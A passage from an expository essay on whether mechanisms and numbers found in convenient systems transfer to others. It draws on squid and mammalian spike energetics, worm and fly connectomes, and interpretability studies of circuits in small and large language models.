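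Studying more species would have prevented only some of these errors. Work on bats exposed the error about theta, but researchers found the one about *Aplysia* in *Aplysia* itself, by using a new recording method and testing the simple account's own predictions. For a researcher who has found a circuit in one network, testing a second network therefore doesn't replace testing the first on less convenient inputs, or vice versa.

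## Whether a mechanism found in an easy system holds in others

The energy a neuron uses to fire a spike is a good test of whether findings transfer between systems. Physiologists have measured it in both squid and mammals, and neuroscientists built on the squid figure before anyone had checked it in a mammal. The three views on how to choose a system imply different approaches to such a figure. People who choose by access would take it from the squid and check other animals later. Supporters of shared organisms would expect it to carry over. Critics of convenient preparations would have measured it in the mammal first.

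### The least sodium a spike can use

After a spike, a pump in the membrane moves the sodium back out and the potassium back in, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions it removes. A spike that lets in more sodium therefore requires more ATP.

Some sodium has to enter, because the membrane stores charge and its voltage cannot change without it. The charge needed is the membrane's capacitance multiplied by the change in voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley, in *Propagation of electrical signals along giant nerve fibres*, give the capacitance of the squid axon as 1 microfarad per square centimetre. For a spike of 100 millivolts, each square centimetre therefore needs

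10⁻⁶ farads × 0.1 volts = 10⁻⁷ coulombs.

A mole of sodium ions carries about 96,500 coulombs, so the minimum is about one picomole. The sodium entry ratio is the amount of sodium that actually enters divided by this minimum.

The ratio is above 1 when sodium is still flowing in while potassium flows out. The two currents then cancel each other electrically, but the pump has to reverse both. Akst's *Neurons don't waste energy* quotes the neuroscientist Michael Häusser, who compared the overlap to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time".

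### Measurements in squid and rats

Physiologists used radioactive tracers to measure how much sodium enters a squid axon. In *Time course of the sodium permeability change* (Atwater, Bezanilla and Rojas, 1970), the experimenters bathed an axon in radioactive sodium, triggered ten spikes a second and measured how much faster the tracer entered than at rest. In one run, an extra 26,406 picomoles per square centimetre entered over 3,744 spikes, or about 7 per spike.

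Earlier tracer experiments had given 3 to 4 picomoles, and Hodgkin and Huxley's equations gave 4.33 at 18.5 °C. In 1975 Hodgkin estimated that about four times the minimum enters, and his estimate became the standard figure.

Rat axons are far too thin for the same experiment, so Henrik Alle and his colleagues used another method in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009). They recorded a spike travelling along a mossy fibre, a thin axon that carries signals within the hippocampus. They then removed a small patch of its membrane and put the patch through the same changes in voltage. Almost all the sodium current was over before the potassium current began, and the total sodium entry was only 1.3 times the minimum.

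Alle told Akst that his group had shown this in one kind of axon, and that others would have to check whether it was an exception. His caution was justified. In *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost*, Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues (2012) measured the overlap of the two currents in pyramidal neurons, the main output cells of the cortex. They found that starting a spike and sending it down the axon was inefficient, but its spread back into the dendrites, the branches that receive input, was efficient. They concluded that the axon is less efficient so that it can conduct rapid series of spikes reliably.

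In *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018) expected an even worse result in basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours with very brief, frequent spikes. Brief spikes need a strong potassium current, which ought to overlap with the sodium current. But the sodium channels shut quickly and the potassium channels open about an eighth of a millisecond late, so the two currents overlap little.

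| Where | Sodium entry ratio | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon, about 18 °C | about 4 | tracer experiments and the 1952 equations |
| Axons of pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex | 1.8 to 2.3 | overlap of sodium and potassium currents |
| Axons of basket cells in the hippocampus | 1.6 | recorded spikes replayed to patches of membrane |
| Mossy fibres in the hippocampus | 1.3 | recorded spikes replayed to patches of membrane |

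The second decimal place means little in any of these figures. When Hu and colleagues instead compared the sodium charge directly with the charge needed to change the voltage, they got 1.46 for the same kind of axon. The difference between the squid and the mammals is much larger than the difference between these methods, though the mammalian axons also differ considerably from one another.

### A brain's energy budget with the squid's figure in it

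In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how rodents' brains divide their energy among different tasks in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They calculated the minimum sodium entry needed for a spike and multiplied it by 4, a factor taken from the squid. Spikes used 47% of the energy spent on signalling, more than anything else. According to BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*, signalling used a total of 3.29 billion molecules of ATP per neuron per second, for neurons that fire four times a second.

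Correcting the share takes only a few lines. Suppose the original total is 100 units, of which spikes use 47 and everything else uses 53. Measurements on the cell bodies of cortical pyramidal neurons gave a ratio of 1.24, so the cost of spikes falls to

47 × 1.24 / 4 = 14.6 units.

The new total is 53 + 14.6 = 67.6 units, and spikes account for 14.6 / 67.6, or about 22%. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used the same ratio in a full recalculation and got 21%. The rest of the budget also agrees to within a percentage point:

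| Share of signalling energy | 2001 | Recomputed here from the 2001 shares | Published in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 19% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Replacing one number borrowed from squid meant that synapses, rather than spikes, were estimated to use the most energy. This mattered outside squid research. Brain scans that detect changes in blood flow depend on energy use, and Häusser thought the mossy fibre result meant that an active region in a scan mainly reflects synaptic transmission. The high estimate of the energy used by spikes had also led to a proposal that the brain could sustain an average of less than 0.2 spikes per neuron per second.

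A number measured in one type of mammalian neuron may not hold for others either. With the ratios from layer 5 axons, the same calculation gives spikes 29% to 34% of the energy budget. For the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues used different ratios for different cells, from 1.04 for granule cells to 2 for the large Purkinje cells. The estimated share of signalling energy used by spikes there fell from 36% to 17%, and maintaining the resting voltage used the most, at 54%. The new cortical budget would therefore be wrong for the cerebellum, even in the same animal.

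Comparing the total with measurements would not have exposed the error. The revised budget, including an allowance for the cell's general upkeep, comes to 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, below the 33 to 50 measured in rats. Howarth and colleagues think the shortfall is most likely due to uncertainty about upkeep. Putting the squid's ratio back raises the estimate to about 37, which is within the measured range, but only because the wrong ratio compensates for a different error.

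*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, still gives the older estimate that spikes use nearly half of neurons' energy, then explains that measurements have shown this to be too high. It adds that earlier energy budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter, so the newer estimates could change too.

### When the mechanism transfers but its numbers do not

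Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the spike in squid still holds in rats, where sodium also flows in, potassium flows out, and the voltage controls both. A mechanism transfers to another system when the same kinds of parts affect one another in the same way there, as they do in this case. A parameter, which here means any number in the description of a mechanism and not only a network's weights, transfers when its value is also the same. The squid's sodium entry ratio did not transfer to mammals.

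Much of the difference may be due to temperature. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, simulated a squid axon and a cortical axon with equations of the type Hodgkin and Huxley devised. At 18 °C, both had a ratio of about 4. At 37 °C, the simulated cortical axon had a ratio of 1.41. Warmth speeds up the process that shuts the sodium channels, so less sodium enters while potassium is leaving. When Yu and colleagues held that process at a constant speed and let the others speed up, the ratio rose with temperature instead of falling.

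Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, got a ratio of 3.85 from the squid equations at 18 °C and 11.2 at 6.3 °C. Of the seven neurons they simulated, some from vertebrates and some from invertebrates had spikes that used little energy. A honeybee neuron used less sodium per spike than a fast-firing mouse neuron, partly because its spikes were much smaller. Temperature cannot explain all of the variation, since the rat axons in the table differ at similar temperatures.

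Researchers could have seen from the squid results alone that sodium entry was likely to differ in mammals. Atwater and colleagues calculated that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predict a net sodium entry of 7.96 picomoles at 12 °C, nearly twice the 4.33 at 18.5 °C. A number that changes that much over six or seven degrees in one axon was unlikely to stay the same in an animal almost twenty degrees warmer. Researchers can vary the conditions in an easy system to find out, with little effort, which of its numbers are safe to apply to other systems.

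Sengupta and colleagues found that changing the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents could make a spike use more than ten times as much energy without changing its shape. The shape of spikes in mammals would therefore not have been enough to show how much energy they use. Two systems can produce the same output by the same general mechanism and still differ greatly in an important quantity such as energy use.

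The same distinction applies to circuits in networks. The claim that a network moves a name from one token to another is about mechanism. Claims about which heads do this, in which layers, and how much of the behaviour they account for are more like claims about the sodium entry ratio. Interpretability researchers have tested both kinds of claim and found quite different results for each.

### Induction heads

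The circuit that researchers have found in the most language models is probably the induction head. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Tolliver" and later reaches another "Mrs". A model that has never seen the name before can still predict "Tolliver", in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one attention head adds to each token's numbers a record of the token before it. The numbers for "Tolliver" now include the information that "Mrs" came first.
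2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for a token whose record matches "Mrs". It finds "Tolliver" and raises that token's score.

The second step uses the result of the first, so a model of the usual design needs at least two layers to do this. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic worked out the circuit in toy models with two attention layers and no neurons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) looked for it in 34 networks, the largest with 13 billion parameters. A convenient test is to give a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Knowing English doesn't help it predict the second copy, so a model that predicts that copy well has to be using the first.

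Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in all the networks they studied that had more than one layer. The heads appeared during a short period early in training, when the networks also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability, called in-context learning, by how much better a network predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

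The evidence was strongest for the smallest networks, where removing the induction heads showed that they caused much of the improvement. For the largest networks, the researchers had only the timing and the heads' behaviour on test sequences, which they described as correlational evidence. They could say with some confidence that the mechanism was present at 13 billion parameters, but not how much it contributed.

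In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared how much induction heads and function-vector heads contribute to in-context learning. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task that the prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head in turn from 12 models from several families. The models' ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

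The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because predicting the 500th token is a different test from learning a task from examples. But using the role of induction heads in small models to predict how large ones learn tasks would have led to much the same error as in the 2001 energy budget, because the mechanism exists in both systems but contributes a different amount in each.

Searching large models for a circuit already known from small ones can also lead researchers to miss other mechanisms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2025), describes a second set of heads that copy the meaning of whole words instead of individual tokens. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Both sets were present in four open-weight models (a Pythia, an OLMo and two versions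 of Llama).

### Following circuits through Pythia

Most studies of circuits examine a fully trained network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues tested whether the results hold at other stages of training and in models of other sizes. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. With an automatic version of patching, they found the circuits for four narrow tasks, including identifying the indirect object of a sentence and choosing a year later than a given one.

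The models learned each task after reading roughly the same amount of text, whatever their size. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but their combined method stayed much the same. The same types of head also tended to appear in models of different sizes. The number of parts in a circuit was less stable. It was generally higher in larger models, and it could rise or fall considerably during training without a change of method.

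This is strong evidence that models of different sizes, or at different checkpoints, can use the same mechanism, at least for simple tasks. But a list of attention heads from one checkpoint may be out of date by the next. The study cannot show that a network trained on other data would use the same method, because all Pythia models share their training text.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2023) tested whether a circuit found on one task is reused on another. They first found that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects also appears in the larger GPT-2 medium. They then gave GPT-2 medium a different task, naming the colour of one object in a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits for the two tasks were the same, but the model often chose the wrong colour.

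The heads that steer the model away from the wrong name didn't steer it away from the wrong colour. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did in the original task raised accuracy from about 50% to 94%. This successful repair is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a resemblance between two diagrams, because it used knowledge of one task to predict what would help in another. However, both tasks are short problems in which the model has to pick one of a few words in the prompt.

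### A method that scaled further than its explanation

In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues tried the usual circuit analysis techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how the model gets from the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions.

Patching still identified a small set of heads and layers of neurons that had most of the direct influence on the answer. Some of these heads attended to the letter of the correct option and raised its score. Lieberum and colleagues found that these heads relied partly on an option's position in the list, such as third.

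They then replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters to test the explanation under different conditions, much as one might change the temperature of a squid axon. Position in the list still explained some, but not all, of what the heads did. With the ordinary letters, position and letter always go together, so an experiment using only those would have made the explanation look more complete than it was.

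The Chinchilla study showed that the tools could work on a large model, which many people doubted at the time. It did not test whether a circuit found in a small network recurs in a large one, because the analysis started from scratch on Chinchilla. Outsiders could not repeat the work because DeepMind never released the model. Methods have since advanced, as Anthropic's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show, but the distinction still matters because a method can transfer to a larger network even when no particular finding does.

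### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks let researchers change one feature of the design and see whether the mechanism changes. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues did this with modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They use the name "Clock" for the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found, because it adds two angles as one might add hours. When they made the attention step weigh both numbers equally, instead of letting the network learn the weights, they found that the network used a different method.

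The second method, the Pizza, also starts by placing the numbers *a* and *b* on a circle, at the angles *wa* and *wb*. It then takes the midpoint between them. The horizontal position of the midpoint is

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2),

and the vertical position is the same with sines in place of the cosines of *wa*, *wb* and *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The network works out which answer belongs to that line, rather like finding the slice of a pizza that contains a crumb. Its score for an answer *c* is roughly

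|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Clock's score has only the second factor. The first factor is a weakness of the Pizza because it is nearly zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Modulo 113 and at the frequency *k* = 14, the factor is only 0.014 for any two numbers that differ by 4. At *k* = 35 it is 0.73 for the same numbers, so a network that uses several frequencies can still get the right answer.

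Researchers can use this difference to tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the distance between *a* and *b*. Both methods place the input numbers on circles and give the right answers, so neither feature distinguishes them. Finding a familiar representation in a second network is therefore not enough to show that it uses the same mechanism.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention step gradually between the two designs. The networks switched methods fairly abruptly, and some seemed to use several imperfect methods at once. This experiment gives better evidence about the cause of a difference than a comparison of two language models could, because language models differ in many ways at once, but the evidence covers only modular addition.

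Researchers still disagree about whether these are two mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes them as versions of one procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the groups together leave only one. Both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. As with the locust and the pigeon, whether the mechanism counts as the same depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Predicting which pairs of numbers will be hard for a network, for example, requires the more detailed description.

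### Transfer between families of models

More recent studies have compared networks that differ in more than size. *Towards Universality* (2025), by Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues, compared a small Pythia with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads and instead carries forward a running summary of the text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both models and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other. Mamba also had a counterpart of the induction circuit, although it stored information about each token one position later than a transformer would.

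That small shift would mislead someone who looked for the transformer's circuit at exactly the same positions. The comparison is good evidence that the mechanism does not require attention, but because both models learned from the same text, it does not show how much of their similarity comes from the data.

Addition allows a comparison across a much wider gap, from the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to ordinary language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models represent whole numbers on a kind of helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks the numbers' size. Changing activations along the helix changed the models' answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the Clock.

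The circles have different periods, however. The network that added modulo 113 used five frequencies that suit that number, whereas the main circles in the language models repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100, as expected for decimal numbers. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, this is another mechanism that transferred without its parameters, and the toy model was a better guide to language models than one would expect from its artificial task.

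Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and argued that the models combine many such rules of thumb rather than follow one general method. Like Kantamneni and Tegmark, they studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement is not simply due to different networks. Neurons that respond to regular patterns in numbers could be part of a calculation on circles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not work out every step in how the models combine two helices. There is therefore better evidence that the representation transferred than that the whole algorithm did.

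Matching behaviour alone is weak evidence that two networks share a mechanism, as the planted quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* suggest. To find out whether they do, researchers have to repeat in the second network the interventions they made in the first.

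## Whether a complete description of a small system explains what it does

Comparing a mechanism across two systems assumes that someone has worked it out in at least one of them. Brenner wanted a very small animal because he hoped that biologists could describe it completely and would then understand it. If a complete description is enough, a field should pick the smallest useful system and describe all of it. If not, size matters less, and the choice should depend more on which experiments a system allows. Biologists have had most of the worm's wiring since 1986, and anyone with a copy of a neural network has all of its wiring from the start, so both fields have had a chance to test whether a complete description is enough.

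### Eight thousand prints

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Brenner's group in Cambridge began making one for the worm in the 1970s. As Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes, they preserved worms in a fixative, sliced them very thinly and photographed the slices through an electron microscope. Each nerve fibre appeared as a small outline among many others. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner labelled the outlines by hand on about 8,000 prints so that they could follow each fibre from slice to slice and note its synapses.

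"The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*", a 340-page paper published in 1986, maps the hermaphrodite worm's 302 neurons and sorts them into just under 120 types. About 5,000 chemical synapses connect the neurons to one another, and another 2,000 connect them to muscles. There are also about 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to the next.

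Even this map was incomplete. White and colleagues had pieced it together from several worms, and it lacked part of the wiring in the nerve cord along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which presented a corrected map in 2011, notes that earlier attempts to complete the map had assumed, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of others.

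### Which synapses matter

The map was useful almost immediately. A worm wriggles backwards when something touches its head and forwards when something touches its tail. Martin Chalfie, then a postdoctoral researcher with Brenner, used the map and earlier results to predict which neurons passed the signal from the touch sensors to the muscles. When he killed those neurons with a laser, the worms lost the responses he expected them to lose. He told Scientific American that without the map nobody would have known which cells were connected.

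But the map alone would not have been enough to identify the right connections, and ranking them by number of synapses would have led to the wrong cells. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 types of neuron. Only one of those types is essential for the response, and the touch neurons connect to it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the essential link is two gap junctions out of 58 synapses.

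At a debate at Columbia University in 2012, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that much of what biologists know about its rapid behaviours came from using the connectome, and that her laboratory looks at the wiring before every experiment. The touch response supports them both, because the wiring diagram narrowed the worm's 302 neurons to a few candidates, but researchers had to destroy cells with a laser to find out which of those the response depends on.

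By 2013, biologists had found a role in behaviour for over 60% of the worm's neuron types. They still did not know what most of the connections did, or even which chemical synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

### One diagram, several circuits

Some neurons take part in opposite behaviours. The sensory neuron ADL, for example, responds to a pheromone, a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions make the worm more likely to gather with others. Both routes are in the diagram, and which one has more influence depends on the circumstances.

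The difference often comes from neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond the synapse and change how neurons behave for seconds, minutes or hours. They include small proteins called neuropeptides. In the worm, one neuropeptide receptor can effectively silence the gathering route while the same sensory neurons continue to perform their other functions. An electron microscope shows where synapses are but not where neuromodulators go.

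Crabs and lobsters provide the best-studied case. About 30 neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach, produce two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs all the time and squeezes the passage to the gut. The gastric mill rhythm runs intermittently and moves teeth inside the stomach. Eve Marder, at Brandeis University, and others showed that some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other when the neuromodulators change. The neurons are so densely interconnected that no fixed boundary separates the two circuits, though researchers draw them separately for convenience.

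### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The obvious way to fill in what a diagram leaves out is to measure how signals travel. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, a sign of activity. They held 113 worms still for up to 40 minutes each, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. The experiments covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

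In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Many other pairs showed some response, but not consistently enough to pass this strict test. Pairs directly connected by a synapse were more likely to pass than pairs several steps apart, as the wiring suggests. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed a separate test for having no response.

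Signals can also reach a neuron through intermediate cells, so a direct comparison with the map would be unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression. They scored the predicted responses with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The score was below 0. They then fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the map, without adding new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor, so under the simulation's assumptions, unknown strengths and signs could not explain the whole mismatch.

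Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. In 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators, fewer pairs of neurons responded than in normal worms, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In one well-known pair, the sending neuron's ordinary transmitter can inhibit the receiving neuron, but the sender excites it because the sender also releases a neuropeptide.

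The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. However, the worms were immobilised, and were less active than normal worms even before that. A response between two neurons also shows only that a signal got through, not the route it took.

### A wireless map and mismatched modules

In 2023, another group published a "wireless" connectome of the worm, which matches the neurons that make each neuropeptide with the neurons that have a receptor for it. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons have on average more of these links than synaptic ones. The map shows which signals are possible, but researchers still have to observe whether neurons send them.

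Andrew Leifer, whose laboratory made the signal atlas, thought the atlas and the wiring map might still agree in their broad organisation even if they disagreed about individual pairs. His group looked in both for modules, which are sets of neurons with many links among themselves. The modules mostly differed, except in the pharynx, a feeding organ whose neurons are largely separate from the rest. The lists of the best-connected neurons also mostly differed, although one pair involved in crawling backwards appeared on both.

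In the worm, where researchers could check, the shape of the wiring mostly did not reveal how the system divides its work. Analysts of large networks often assume that it does when they study features such as clusters and hubs.

### Scrambling the wires

The wiring still matters. In a second study from Leifer's group, Matthew Creamer trained a model on part of the atlas's recordings and tested it on the rest. The model could send signals only along connections in the connectome. It predicted the held-out responses, including some between neurons with no synapse between them, by sending signals indirectly through other neurons. When Creamer scrambled the connections or removed the restriction, the model did badly.

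The control with scrambled wiring makes this convincing. A flexible model can fit many recordings, so success with the real connectome would have been weak evidence if a scrambled one had worked as well. The result also suggests that the 2023 simulation failed partly because it handled the network's dynamics too simply. For instance, a neuron may excite a neighbour that then silences it, and Creamer designed the model to allow for such feedback.

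Leifer concludes that most signalling happens along the wires. That is probably right for the worm as a whole, but less certain for any particular pair of neurons. A model without wireless links may wrongly attribute a neuropeptide's effect to an indirect route through synapses. Creamer says that wireless signals may be very important for individual connections. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the source of the causal influence can be found only in the model, and suggested testing it on the sensory system, where biologists already understand some of the pathways.

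Others are building models of smaller parts. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers the neurons that drive crawling. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the resulting map with the atlas. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours crawling forwards.

### Twenty million versions of a rhythm

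Researchers who know the wiring and can see what the animal does might hope to work out the unknown synapse strengths from the behaviour. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this on the pyloric rhythm, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, made several versions of each, chose a range of strengths for each synapse, and simulated every combination, more than 20 million in all.

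About 450,000 of these networks, a little over 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that the group had recorded from lobsters. Some had almost indistinguishable output but very different synapses and membrane properties. The rhythm alone was therefore not enough to tell which of the 450,000 resembled a given lobster's circuit.

Averaging several working versions may also produce one that doesn't work, as Marder and others had shown two years earlier for a model of a single neuron. This calls for caution about the worm atlas, which averages the responses of 113 animals, although those worms were genetically much more alike than wild lobsters are.

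Altering the circuit does not always reveal the animal's mechanism either. In a simulation of five neurons, the central neuron could be switched from a fast rhythm to a slow one by changing the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses that reach it, or the inhibition between its neighbours. A researcher who found one of these changes could reproduce the switch perfectly and still be wrong about how the animal produces it.

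Recording from a few neurons may help more than refining the wiring map. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated pairs of networks that had the same wiring but different properties in their neurons and synapses. The two networks in a pair often behaved quite differently. But when the researchers adjusted one network to match the recorded activity of a small number of neurons in the other, the activity of the remaining neurons usually matched too. This fits the worm result, where the connectome predicted responses well only once Creamer combined it with recordings.

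### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly provides the strongest evidence that wiring can be enough for some purposes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulates over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the fly's connectome. Every simulated neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs, gradually losing what it has accumulated, and spiking if the total reaches a threshold. A neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The researchers had to adjust only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

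Researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain and noted which others became active. These included neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The researchers also used the simulation to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, its feeding tube, and confirmed many of the predictions by stimulating those neurons with light in living flies. With the same simulation, they identified a small set of neurons that make a fly groom its antennae.

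The model has no neuropeptides or gap junctions, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It probably worked anyway largely because of the questions it was used to answer. Feeding and grooming are quick responses with fairly few steps from sensor to muscle, much like the worm's response to touch. Predicting which neurons become active is also easier than predicting how strongly every neuron responds to every other, as the worm simulation had to do. In the fly's visual system, some cells do not respond as the connectome predicts.

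Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, used another method to fill in the missing connection strengths in the fly's visual system. They simulated part of the system with its real wiring and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion, which the fly's visual system is known to do. Many simulated cells then responded to moving images as the real ones do. Because the researchers knew what the circuit was for, they could do without many measurements, which supports Krakauer's argument for studying behaviour first.

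### A proposal to finish the worm

Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, want to complete the project Brenner began. They propose to find, for every neuron and muscle cell in the worm, the rule that turns its inputs into its output. They would then combine the rules into a simulation, connect it to a simulated body and check that it reacts as a worm does to any stimulus or intervention.

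Haspel and colleagues argue that missing data has been the main obstacle to simulating the worm. OpenWorm, an earlier simulation project, had good information about how worms swim and how their muscles work, but it had to rely on whatever biologists had published about the neurons, because nobody had done experiments designed to supply the data a simulation needs. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 pairs (302 × 302), and Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated setup could record from and stimulate 50,000 worms a year. In a mouse, by contrast, a single neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs, about as many as there are connections in the entire worm.

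The simulation would have to crawl, feed, lay eggs, defecate and mate. The project leaves out learning because it is slow compared with the planned experiments. This is a large omission for a project with "entire" in its title, but it is sensible because an animal that changes during the measurements is much harder to measure.

Even a perfect simulation would not by itself explain the worm. Haspel and colleagues call prediction only the first step, and hope to translate the simulated activity into ideas such as memory and decision-making. At first, they would understand the simulation no better than the worm itself, but they could read every value in it and easily repeat any experiment. Interpretability researchers are already in this position with any open-weight model.

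### Donkey Kong on a known chip

Konrad Kording, one of the researchers behind the worm proposal, had already studied a system with no missing data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), he and Eric Jonas applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and video games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

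They first removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might destroy part of a brain. Removing certain transistors stopped one game from starting but not the other two. A transistor that only Donkey Kong happened to need still does some small general job, perhaps as part of the circuit that adds numbers, so it would be misleading to call it a Donkey Kong transistor.

Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. A statistical search for patterns across all the transistors did find the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could not derive from these results an engineer's account of the chip, in which registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit combines them, and the chip carries out instructions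 one after another.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a processor is not much like a brain. Engineers designed it with little redundancy, so removing a part often has drastic effects, and methods that fail on it might still work on a brain. The choice of behaviours was also unhelpful, because Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, which can run thousands of others. If they had asked how the chip adds two numbers, they would have learned much more by removing transistors.

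That objection strengthens their main conclusion, because it means they needed a better question. They already had all the data. Nanda and colleagues also had complete data on the modular addition network, but they asked about a single task that suited Fourier analysis.

### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests how much complete data helps researchers explain tiny networks trained on clear, simple tasks. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. AlgZoo is its collection of these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

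ARC has a demanding definition of an explanation. Someone who understands why a network succeeds should be able to estimate its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples. One way to judge the estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. If sampling is more accurate, the explanation is not yet good enough.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They take in one number at a time and update a few neurons at each step. The simplest has two neurons, ten parameters and lists of two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. With the list 3, 5 it works like this:

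1. After the first number, one neuron holds 3 and the other holds 0. (For −3 they would hold 0 and 3, because neither can be negative.)
2. After the second number, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, which is 2. The other neuron would hold any difference in the opposite direction, so it holds 0.
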